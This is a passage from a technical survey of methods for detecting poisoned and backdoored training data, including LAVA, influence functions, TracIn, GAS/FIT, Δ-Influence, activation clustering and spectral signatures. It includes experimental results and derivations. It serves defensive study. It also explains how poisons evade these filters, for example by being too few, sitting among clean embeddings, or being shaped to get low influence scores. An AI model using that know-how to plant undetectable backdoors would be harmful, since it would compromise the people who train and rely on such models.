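| Blended cartoon, traffic signs | 1,764 (5%) | 5,000 | 1,764 | About 35% | 3,236 | 246 |

LAVA did much better than chance in every case, but most of the pictures it removed were clean. On CIFAR-10, the defender would have to remove 16% of the training set to find four fifths of the Trojan poisons, and 22% to find the same share of the collision poisons. Automatic removal might still be acceptable, since Just and colleagues found that a model kept most of its accuracy after they removed the lowest-valued 15% of a clean dataset, but checking 11,000 pictures by hand to find 40 poisons would be hard to justify.

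The 500 Trojan poisons that might remain are also a concern, because Tsipras and colleagues planted a backdoor on the same dataset with about 75. Just and colleagues report that removing examples with LAVA began to weaken the Trojan attack early, whereas most other methods had no effect until they had removed over 13,000 pictures. A gradient-based method that tracks how each example changes the loss on the reference set found these poisons about as well as LAVA did.

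For the feature-collision attack, the best competing method needed more than twice as many removals as LAVA to find 80% of the poisons. Removing pictures in LAVA's order reduced the model's confidence that the cat was a frog to below 40%. The test used one target, so it does not show how often the defence would work.

A single score per picture does not show what is wrong with a flagged picture, which a reviewer would also want to know. *2D-OOB* (Sun, Shen and Kwon, 2024) scores individual pixels instead. It trains 1,000 small decision trees on random parts of the data and checks which pixels help the trees predict a picture's label. On pictures already known to be poisoned, the highest-scoring pixels usually belonged to the trigger. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value.

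### Why a changed label is easier to find than a collision

Optimal transport can match a picture of a truck with the Trojan square and the label "airplane" to the reference airplanes, which share its label but look very different, or to the reference trucks, which look similar but have a distant label. The distance is large either way, whatever the trigger looks like. A large trigger increases it further, which is how Just and colleagues explain the especially good result with the blended cartoon.

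A poisoned frog image that contains a trace of a cat is still labelled "frog". Matching it to the reference frogs therefore adds almost no distance for the label, and the only extra distance comes from the attack's change to the image's embedding. Plenty of clean frog images are just as far from the typical frog because of an odd background or a strange angle. The poisoned image adds only slightly more than average to the total distance, and thousands of clean images add about as much.

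The table shows this contrast less clearly than one might expect. LAVA found at least four times as many Trojan poisons as random removal would, and 3.6 times as many collision poisons. Most of the gap in precision comes from the base rate, since the Trojan poisons were 50 times as common. But blending a whole photograph into another is a fairly crude way to cause a collision. A poison with smaller changes, designed for a different feature extractor from the one LAVA uses, might have an ordinary embedding and therefore an ordinary value.

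LAVA also detects mislabeled pictures better when the wrong class differs more from the true one. In another experiment, Just and colleagues took all the pictures of one class and scattered them among the other classes. When deer were placed in the "truck" class, 94% of the first 500 pictures LAVA flagged were deer. When cats were placed in the "dog" class, only 46% were cats.

Just and colleagues acknowledge that LAVA could be vulnerable to poisons made to resemble clean data. Gradient matching is an obvious concern because its poisons leave no trace in labels or embeddings. KNN-Shapley relies on the same information, so it should have the same weakness, but none of the tests described here included gradient matching.

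### How much trusted data the scores need

A reference set of 10,000 pictures is a fifth of the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Just et al. argue that a set this size is easy to obtain because crowd workers charged about $12 to label 1,000 pictures, or about $120 for the whole set. But an attacker could be one of those workers. If poisoned examples get into the reference set, matching ones in the training set are close to them, so their transport scores fall and they look less suspicious.

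LAVA found bad data considerably better than a simpler method that Just and colleagues tested. With this much clean data, a defender can train a classifier on it and flag every training picture whose label differs from the classifier's prediction, but their classifier was only about 65% accurate.

LAVA does much worse with less reference data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels changed (12,500 pictures), results with 5,000 reference pictures were close to those with 10,000. With 2,000, the defender had to remove half of the training set to find 80% of the mislabelled pictures, while a random half would have contained 50% of them. LAVA still did better than the other methods when every method had only 500 reference pictures.

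The reference set must also contain the same kinds of data as the training set, in similar proportions. Just and colleagues gave one training set twice as many frogs as any other class and used LAVA to remove the surplus. This helps balance a dataset, but it also shows that a clean example can get a low value only because there are too many like it. Data from a legitimate source that is missing from the reference set would presumably look suspicious for the same reason.

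Both methods also assume that each label names the class its picture belongs to. *CAVA* (2026) tested KNN-Shapley on data in which each label is supposed to name a class the picture does not belong to. KNN-Shapley ranked the erroneous labels, which named the picture's true class, as the most valuable because they agreed with the reference set.

### Tests with smaller reference sets and other attacks

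Zhu and colleagues compared KNN-Shapley and LAVA on 10,000 training examples with only 300 reference examples. They used CIFAR-10 with 3% of the examples poisoned, by either *BadNets* or feature collision, and news articles with 10% poisoned. In one news test, the trigger was a writing style and the labels were correct. In the other, the poisons were meant for a language model's fine-tuning data.

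LAVA did poorly against *BadNets* and the writing-style attack, even though poisons with changed labels should be the easiest for it to detect. The small reference set is a likely reason, but the trigger and other details also differed from the original tests. LAVA did well on the fine-tuning data and was slightly ahead of every other method in the early part of the feature-collision test. In that test, 3% of the examples were poisoned, 30 times the rate in Just and colleagues' experiment.

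Zhu and colleagues were also testing their own method, KAIROS, which did better than KNN-Shapley in all four tests. It replaces transport with a simpler calculation:

score(x) = average similarity of x to the reference set − average similarity of x to the rest of the training set

The score is low where there are many training examples but few reference examples, as there would be around a cluster of similar poisons. A second term lowers the score if a classifier trained on the reference set disagrees with the label. In a test on film reviews, a fifth of which had random words replaced, LAVA needed 9,000 reference reviews to reach 77% accuracy, while KAIROS needed 30. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, but they agree with Just and colleagues' own finding that LAVA needs a lot of reference data.

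Detectors designed for poisons also work with small reference sets. *SCR* (2026) tests one on twelve backdoor attacks, with both changed and correct labels, using 30 clean examples per class. The eight other detectors in its comparison do not include KNN-Shapley or LAVA, so it is unclear how these general-purpose scores would rank against current specialised detectors.

Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, tested KNN-Shapley and LAVA against an attacker who hides selected entries in a table, rather than adding new data, to make an important variable look irrelevant in a statistical analysis. The analyst fills each gap with the average of the visible entries, then scores the completed rows and discards the worst. The defence succeeds if the variable becomes statistically significant again, with a p-value (the probability of seeing so strong an effect by chance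 alone) below 0.05.

KNN-Shapley succeeded on a dataset of Californian house prices after the analyst discarded 30% of the rows. LAVA failed on a dataset of wine ratings, where the p-value was still close to 0.1 after half of the rows were discarded. The two methods were tested on different datasets, so the experiment does not show that KNN-Shapley is the better defence. Koyuncu and colleagues add that, despite the defence, the model's coefficients remained six to seven times closer to those the attacker wanted than to the true ones.

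## Tracing a wrong prediction back to the examples that caused it

Data valuation measures whether a training example helps or harms accuracy over a whole set of inputs. A defender who already has an affected input can instead ask which training examples caused the model's output on that input. This suits backdoors much better, because a poison can have no effect on clean inputs and still do harm on triggered ones. In the earlier illustration with two clean examples and one poison, the poison's value was 0 on clean inputs and −60 on triggered ones.

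*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to investigating a cyberattack after it has happened. The investigator has the input, the wrong answer, the trained model and the full training set, and works back to the examples responsible. If the developer kept records of where the data came from, the investigator may be able to trace those examples to an unreliable supplier or a breached server. An investigation can also catch poisons that someone added after a filter had run. But a false positive is more serious here than in ordinary filtering, because it can lead to a false accusation.

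Lin and colleagues traced wrong predictions to the training examples that caused them by training many models on random subsets of the data. In an attack on ImageNet, they found 78% of the poisons and flagged no clean pictures. Other methods need less computation because they train the model once and estimate each example's influence from gradients.

### The influence function

The main tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. It estimates how leaving one example out of training would change a prediction, without retraining the model.

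Suppose training has reached the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, so the average gradient there is zero. If we give one training example *z* a little extra weight ε, the average gradient at θ becomes ε*g*_z, where *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The minimum has therefore moved, and we need to work out how far.

That depends on the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A small move δ changes the average gradient by *H*δ. At the new minimum the two changes cancel:

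*H*δ + ε*g*_z = 0, so δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*_z

Removing *z* altogether amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*, which moves the parameters by (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹*g*_z. To see what this does to the affected input, let *g*_t be the gradient on that input when it carries the wrong label that the model gave it. The loss on the wrong answer then changes by about

influence(*z*, *t*) = (1/*n*) · *g*_tᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

A positive value means that the model would be less confident in its error without *z*. The defender computes this value for every training example and looks at the examples with the highest values.

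The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average loss has curvature 4 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The affected input has gradient *g*_t = (1, 1), example A has gradient (2, 0), and example B has gradient (0, 0.5). The dot product with *g*_t is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, which ranks A higher. Dividing by the curvature gives 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. B now has ten times A's influence, because changing the second parameter raises the loss on the other examples only slightly.

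Koh and Liang studied a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that many of the training pictures that hurt its recognition of a given 7 were themselves 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt.

Computing *H* directly is impractical for a neural network. With ten million parameters, *H* would have 10¹⁴ entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating the vector *H*⁻¹*g*_t iteratively, using products of *H* with a vector. Each such product for a single example takes about as much computation as a gradient. They compute *H*⁻¹*g*_t once per affected input, after which each training example needs only its own gradient and one multiplication. With a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they took the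 500 training images with the strongest estimated influence on a misclassified digit, removed them one at a time and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

Most current comparisons include two later approximations, EK-FAC and TRAK. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with about two million. TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. The version used in *FrED* (2026) then replaces the Hessian with products of these compressed gradients.

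### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case *H* has no usable inverse. The standard fixes make *H* invertible, but the score then no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

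Removing an example also changes the Hessian, which the formula leaves out. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, show that this makes the estimate too small when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples. For simple classifiers, they correct the estimate by multiplying it by 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of the curvature in an example's own direction that comes from that example alone. If *h* is 0.8, the standard formula gives a fifth of the corrected effect. To test this on poisons, they added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled "truck", to a training set of cars and trucks, and estimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that picture. The corrected formula came much closer to the actual change than the standard one, which tended to underestimate it.

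A more serious problem is that even an accurate leave-one-out score can miss poisons that work as a group. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor performance of influence functions in their tests to this. Against *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

Their own method tests groups of training examples instead. It clusters the examples by their effect on the parameters, removes one cluster's influence from the model at a time using a quick approximation to retraining, and rules out the clusters that have nothing to do with the error. It then splits the remaining examples into new clusters and repeats the process. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, three with changed labels and three with correct ones, precision was above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. Precision depends heavily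 on how much of the data is poisoned, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from experiments where 1% or less was poisoned.

### TracIn and the record of training

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by using the steps that training took. It adds up how much the loss on the affected input changed each time the model was trained on a given example.

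A defender can find poisons using the same approximation that an attacker uses to design them in gradient matching. A training step on example *z* with learning rate η changes the loss on the affected input by about −η(*g*_t · *g*_z).

Storing the parameters after every step would take far too much space, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(*z*, *t*) = Σ_k (η_k / *b*) · *g*_z(θ_k) · *g*_t(θ_k)

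Here θ_k is the parameter vector at checkpoint *k*, η_k is the learning rate at that checkpoint, and *b* is the batch size. The formula doesn't require training to have reached a minimum or the loss to be convex. The defender does need checkpoints from the original training run, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that using only a few may make the estimates less accurate.

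TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not the example was in a recent batch. This removes an element of chance from the original TracIn, which can give two identical examples very different scores if one comes up early in an epoch, while its loss is high, and the other comes up later.

### Why poisons look harmless

Hammoudeh and Lowd built a test that any influence estimator ought to pass. To 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and airplanes, they added 150 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit set, which look nothing like the other pictures, and labelled them all "airplane". A model trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, with a 47.5% error rate, while a model trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane. The 150 added zeros were therefore overwhelmingly responsible for those predictions.

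Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks and used four estimators to rank training images by their influence on the prediction for a new image of a zero. None of the estimators, which included influence functions and TracInCP, consistently ranked zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

This happened because the network learned the zeros very quickly. Their loss often fell several orders of magnitude below that of the clean pictures, and a low loss means a small gradient. For a two-class model, the gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. If *p* is 0.9999 for a poisoned picture and 0.9 for a clean one, the factors are 0.0001 and 0.1, so the clean picture's gradient is 1,000 times as long, other things being equal.

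A gradient's length can easily outweigh its direction. Suppose the poison's gradient is closely aligned with that of the affected input, with a cosine of 0.9, while the clean picture's is nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01. Multiplying these cosines by their matching factors, 0.0001 for the poison and 0.1 for the clean picture, gives 0.00009 and 0.001, so the clean picture scores about eleven times higher.

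Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It is another form of the problem of identical poisons, because each member of a group helps the model fit the others until all of them have tiny gradients. It most affects estimators that use only the final parameters. TracIn also includes points early in training, when the poisons still had a high loss, and its ranking was better, though still poor.

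Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(*z*, *t*) = Σ_k (η_k / *b*) · cos(*g*_z(θ_k), *g*_t(θ_k))

They measured each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. Normalising improved this score for all four estimators, by a factor of up to 25, and consistently put zeros in the top five places. GAS did best by a wide margin.

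The affected input's gradient is largest early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, so without dividing by the gradient's length, one early checkpoint could dominate the sum. A refinement called GAS-L normalises each layer separately. In one network, two layers with 0.04% of the parameters accounted for more than half the length of the gradient, so without separate normalisation they could hide a trace of the attack in any other layer.

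Normalising discards the size of each gradient, which matters in principle because large gradients move the parameters more. GAS therefore measures how similar the gradients' directions are, and no longer estimates what would happen if an example were absent. In practice, normalising still seems worthwhile, even without an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the training images ranked as most influential on an ordinary test image, then retrained the model. At every amount removed, using the normalised rankings damaged that prediction at least as much as using the original ones. Normalising has since become common. *Influcoder* (2026), which works with the gradients of LoRA parameters, also uses the cosine to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients, and Sindlinger and colleagues normalise their gradients for the same reason.

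### Finding the attacked input

GAS still needs an input to start from. Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework for identifying targets, FIT, searches for one among the inputs that the defender is worried about. It looks for inputs on which unusually many training examples have a strong influence. Even poisoning by gradient matching produces this pattern.

FIT first computes the GAS score of every training example on each input under examination. For an ordinary input these scores follow a bell curve fairly closely. For an attacked input there is a second, smaller bump far to the right, which consists of the poisons. FIT converts each score to an anomaly score,

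σ(*z*) = (GAS(*z*, *t*) − median) / *Q*

where *Q* measures the spread of the scores in a way that a minority of extreme values can hardly affect. The ordinary standard deviation would not do, because the poisons themselves would inflate it. FIT then ranks the inputs by their κ-th highest anomaly score. With κ set to 10, for example, an input ranks high only if at least ten training examples have an exceptional influence on it.

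Once FIT has a likely target, it removes the training examples whose anomaly score exceeds a cutoff, retrains the model, and checks whether it still makes the error. If it does, FIT measures influence again and removes more examples. This check determines how much data to remove, which users of most filters have to guess.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried it on four attacks:

| Attack | Success rate before | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy |
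|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor: a burst of noise turns each spoken digit into the next | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor: altered pixels or faint noise | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning: 50 altered film reviews in 67,399 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poisoning: 50 pictures in 25,000 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

These results use GAS on a known target chosen at random. The success rate on that target always fell to zero because FIT keeps removing data until the error disappears. It is more informative that FIT removed little clean data. In the text attack, it removed about 50 poisons and 13 clean reviews, a precision of roughly 80% at a poisoning rate under 0.1%. Removing the poisons behind one triggered input also protected most others. The speech backdoor's success rate over all triggered recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%,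 and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

FIT was also good at finding the target, ranking the attacked inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. In the clean-label image attack, which has only one target, it ranked the attacked photograph first about three times out of four.

The search takes a lot of computation because the defender needs the gradients of all the training examples at every checkpoint and must compare them with each suspected input. For the text attack, which targeted a model with 125 million parameters, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked the inputs using very few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation only on the most suspicious ones.

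They also tested an attacker who knows about GAS and designs the poisons to get low scores. They chose the clean-label image attack because FIT had done worst against it. Evasion made detection only slightly worse. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisons and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target. Evasion also barely lowered the attack's success rate. Under the reduced settings that the experiment required, the attack succeeded 64.3% of the time without evasion and, averaged over four pairs of classes, about 63% with it. This is one evasion strategy, tested by the people who designed the defence, so the result does not rule out a better one.

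According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, FIT should fail if there are fewer poisons than κ, or if poisons make up so much of the data, perhaps 10%, that they no longer stand out. An attack would also get through if its poisons had no more influence on the target than clean examples do, but they leave whether such attacks exist as an open empirical question.

### Comparing influence before and after a change

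*Δ-Influence* addresses the weakness of plain influence scores differently. Li and colleagues use EK-FAC to compute every training example's influence on one affected input. They then replace the input's wrong label with a random one, change the picture in a routine way, such as rotating it, blurring it or shifting its colours, and compute the influence again.

Poisoned examples train the model to make one specific connection between a picture and a wrong label, so their influence drops sharply when the alteration breaks that connection. The influence of most clean examples changes much less, or in no consistent direction. An example with a large gradient may have a high influence on nearly any input, and taking the difference between the scores before and after the alteration should cancel much of that effect.

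A single alteration still gives many false alarms, so Li and colleagues repeat the comparison with several. They flag a training example only if its influence drops by more than a set threshold under almost every alteration, usually all but one.

The alteration had to change both the label and the picture. Against the smooth trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found all the poisoned examples, but with a precision of 6.3%. Changing only the picture found just 26.4% of them, with a precision of 28.9%. Changing both found them all, with a precision of 13.3%.

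Li and colleagues compared the method with five others on the smooth trigger, gradient matching and *BadNets*. Two of the others, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for unusual activity in the model's last hidden layer. The frequency detector looks for the fine ripples that most triggers leave in a picture. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

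| Method | CIFAR-10, smooth trigger | CIFAR-10, gradient matching | CIFAR-10, *BadNets* | CIFAR-100, smooth trigger | CIFAR-100, gradient matching | CIFAR-100, *BadNets* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.3 / 88.3 | 1.4 / 96.8 | 3.6 / 88.3 | 0.5 / 78.4 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 1.3 / 82.6 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2 / 99.1 | 2.1 / 93.4 | 2.2 / 94.9 | 0.6 / 100 | 0.3 / 55.2 | 1.6 / 96.3 |
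| Frequency detector | 0.4 / 3.2 | 10.2 / 93.6 | 8.0 / 72.3 | 0.1 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 78.4 | 5.3 / 85.7 |
| TRAK | 1.4 / 70.6 | 1.0 / 49.8 | 1.9 / 93.6 | 0.5 / 96.8 | 0.2 / 48.0 | 1.4 / 100 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9 / 100 | 0.8 / 17.4 | 2.8 / 67.1 | 0.9 / 96.8 | 0.4 / 47.2 | 3.2 / 70.0 |
| Δ-Influence | 13.3 / 100 | 3.3 / 19.4 | 17.6 / 99.1 | 2.9 / 100 | 2.1 / 62.4 | 37.3 / 96.9 |
| Precision of random removal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

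High recall values in this table mean little without the corresponding precision. Spectral signatures found 96.8% of the gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10, but its precision was 1.4%, which implies that it flagged about 34,600 of the 50,000 training images. Removing that many images at random would have caught 69% of the poisons. TRAK's precision against the same attack was no better than that of random removal.

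On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both found all 500 poisons that used the smooth trigger. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 pictures to do so, a third of the training set, while Δ-Influence flagged about 3,760. Even with Δ-Influence, some 3,260 of the flagged pictures were clean. A developer with plenty of data could delete all the flagged pictures, but an investigator could not accuse someone of poisoning just because a picture they supplied was flagged.

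After removing the flagged pictures, Li and colleagues retrained the model from scratch and counted an attack as defeated if its success rate fell below 5%. Δ-Influence defeated all six attacks with little loss of accuracy. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, defeated three each. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds for every method by searching on validation data, which let them balance detection against false alarms. A defender facing an unknown attack would have to set the thresholds with less information.

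On CIFAR-10, the frequency detector found 93.6% of the gradient-matching poisons, with three times the precision of Δ-Influence. Apparently the small changes to the poisons' pixels leave the same kind of fine ripples as a pasted patch. The detector missed nearly all the pictures with the smooth trigger, which was designed to avoid such ripples.

Using more affected inputs makes the search more precise. Li and colleagues poisoned about a tenth of the pictures in Imagenette, a small selection of ImageNet classes, with *BadNets*. With one affected input, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49.0%. With five, it flagged only the pictures linked to all five, and precision rose to 66.7% while recall stayed at 100%. Using ten inputs brought almost no further improvement. The same rule raised plain EK-FAC's precision from 22.1% with one input to 48.9% with ten. This doesn't help against gradient matching,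 because that attack has only one target.

### A fifth of the poisons

On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the gradient-matching poisons, about 97 of 500, but removing them reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 and left those 97 in the training set, the attack succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, removing the 62.4% that the method had found ended the attack, while removing the remaining 37.6% had no effect.

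They conclude that only a few of the poisons cause the wrong prediction and that Δ-Influence identifies them. This is plausible because only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to approximate the missing gradient, so some poisons can contribute far more than others. Their contributions may also change as training moves away from the parameters for which the attacker designed the poisons.

However, the set whose removal ended the attack also contained around 2,800 clean pictures, all flagged for their influence on the target, while the set whose removal failed to end it contained only poisons. We know from the experiment that the 97 were enough to carry out the attack, but not that removing them alone would have stopped it, because some of the clean pictures may also have supported the wrong answer. Removing just the 97 would have settled this, but Li and colleagues do not report that test.

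Either way, recall is a poor guide to success. If a defender ranked all the training pictures by Δ-Influence score, a randomly chosen gradient-matching poison would rank above a randomly chosen clean picture only 38% of the time, less often than chance. With the smooth trigger, however, a defender must find nearly all the poisons, according to Li and colleagues.

### The need for an affected input

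Tracing can begin only after someone notices the error, on an input that contains the trigger or on the one photograph the attacker chose. Li and colleagues expect such inputs to come from deliberate testing, from monitoring for unusual behaviour, or from incidents after release, when the harm may already have happened. Detection is then relatively quick. For gradient matching on Imagenette, it took about half an hour on one graphics processor, not counting the retraining.

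A model can also give a strange answer without having been poisoned. It may be inaccurate, or someone may have altered the input to fool a model trained on clean data. Tracing such an error would still produce a list of the most influential training examples, but none of them would be poisoned. Even a correct ranking can mislead a reader. When Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on small language models, the top-ranked texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

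Li and colleagues tried using a known poison to find others like it, by running gradient matching with a poisoned training image in place of the affected input. This worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the poisons and the attack still succeeded every time. Their explanation is that poisons act together on the target and have much less effect on one another.

Known poisons are more useful to a method that compares pictures directly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that experts have verified a handful of poisons and a small number of clean pictures. The method trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset to place similar pictures close together, then classifies each training picture by its similarity to the verified ones. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every test of feature collision, gradient matching and a related attack, and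 discarded less than 2% of the data. At least 48% of the discarded pictures were therefore poisons, compared with 3.3% for Δ-Influence against gradient matching. The difficult step is verifying the initial examples, because professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons in a study that *SAGE* cites.

Tracing also depends on an observed error in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a misclassified target and traces the attack to the clients behind it.

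*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures the influence of training examples on one another, so it doesn't need an affected input. Backdoor poisons share a trigger, so removing one should change the model's answer on another more than it would for two clean examples. The method looks for the group with the highest average influence among its members. If the group could be any size, a single closely linked pair would always have the highest average, so the defender has to specify the size, which means knowing or guessing how many poisons there are. The computation also grows quickly with the size of the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 1.25 billion pairs of training pictures, and the time to search for the group rises with the cube of the number of examples.

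## Filters that look for unusual examples

Checking whether each training example looks unusual compared with the rest takes less compute than comparing pairs of examples. The defender needs no affected input, often needs no reference set, and does not measure how any example changes the model's output. The approach assumes that poisons are a minority and that they differ from clean examples in some way the filter can measure.

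### Splitting each class in two

In a model with the *BadNets* backdoor, triggered stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs share a label but activate different neurons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that uses this difference. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and keeps the embedding from the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender then compresses each embedding to ten numbers and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

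k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them consists of poisons. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters. When they poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster held about 15% of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly. The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. It usually gave clean examples their own label and poisons the label of the class they came from, but it costs an extra training run.

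When a tenth of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the model's embeddings separated poisons from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues suggest that embeddings work better because the model has to distinguish the poisons' original class from the target class, but doesn't have to distinguish varieties within a class. When they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class, the clusters still separated poisoned examples from clean ones rather than separating the digits.

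A person checking the data can also judge a cluster more easily than a single example. In a test on film reviews, the smaller cluster contained 479 reviews labeled negative, whose main words included "good", "fun" and the planted trigger.

These tests used visible triggers and changed labels, and the poisons made up roughly a tenth of a class or more. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that embeddings separate poisoned examples from clean ones poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on triggers that work on unpoisoned models, and many clean sets of images scored as high as sets that contained triggered ones. In the *Δ-Influence* comparison, activation clustering flagged about 45% of CIFAR-10, roughly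 as much as discarding one cluster from every class would remove.

### The direction in which a class varies most

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score examples along a single direction instead of splitting the class. Within each class, the defender subtracts the average embedding R̄ from every embedding R(*x*) and finds the unit vector *v* along which the results vary most. The score of an example is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

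score(*x*) = [(R(*x*) − R̄) · *v*]²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores from every class and retrains from scratch.

This works if the poisons determine *v*. Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, and clean bird pictures scatter around (0, 0) with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisons labelled "bird" have the same variances around (0, 10). If a share ε of the class is poison, the distance between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε) · 10² to the vertical variance.

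When ε is 10%, the vertical variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so *v* is vertical. Clean pictures score 2 on average, and poisons score 82. When ε is 1%, the vertical variance is only 1.99, so *v* is horizontal. Poisons and clean pictures both score 4 on average, so the filter misses the poisons even though they are as far from the clean pictures as before.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

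‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the two groups' average embeddings and σ² is the largest variance either group may have in any direction. A cutoff then exists such that less than a share ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a share ε of the poisons score below it. The required distance is 7.7σ when a tenth of the class is poison and 24.5σ when a hundredth is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example with 10% poison works even though its distance is only 5σ.

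Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a small mark to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In 14 of the 16 main runs, the filter left ten poisons or fewer. The worst run left 57 of 250, and its backdoor was the weakest, succeeding 74.2% of the time before filtering. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most about one percentage point more often than on a model trained without poison. Merging cats and dogs into one varied class did not hide the poisons. Like activation clustering, the method failed on raw pixels.

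Correctly labelled poisons are harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisons that carry no visible trigger and whose embeddings lie among those of the target class. The filter flagged 135 of 800 pictures. The 800 included 100 poisons, but for most pairs of classes the filter found none of them, even when the researchers specified which class to search. A random choice of 135 pictures would have caught about 17, so these poisons were evidently less extreme than ordinary pictures.

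### Neighbours with a different label

The deep k-NN defence looks for poisons made by feature collision, whose neighbours have different labels from their own. It finds the *k* training examples nearest to each picture and removes the picture if its label differs from the most common label among them. The 2021 overview also recommends it against the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons.

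The choice of *k* matters because a poison's nearest neighbours can be other poisons. Suppose 50 poisons labelled "frog" sit close together among the airplanes. The ten nearest neighbours of each poison are also labelled "frog", so a filter with *k* = 10 keeps it. The other 49 poisons are outvoted only when at least 50 airplanes are counted, so *k* has to be 99 or more. But with *k* at 99, a clean class of only 40 examples can lose every vote, and the filter may then delete the whole class. Neighbour checks also do nothing against gradient matching, whose poisons lie among clean pictures with the same label.

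### How an example's loss changes during training

Some filters use the loss on each example during training. Researchers initially assumed that a model learns a trigger quickly, so poisons would have unusually low loss in the first epochs. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) show that poisons often had higher loss than clean examples in two attacks. One was a partial backdoor, which works only on inputs from one class. The other was Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 0.05% of the data.

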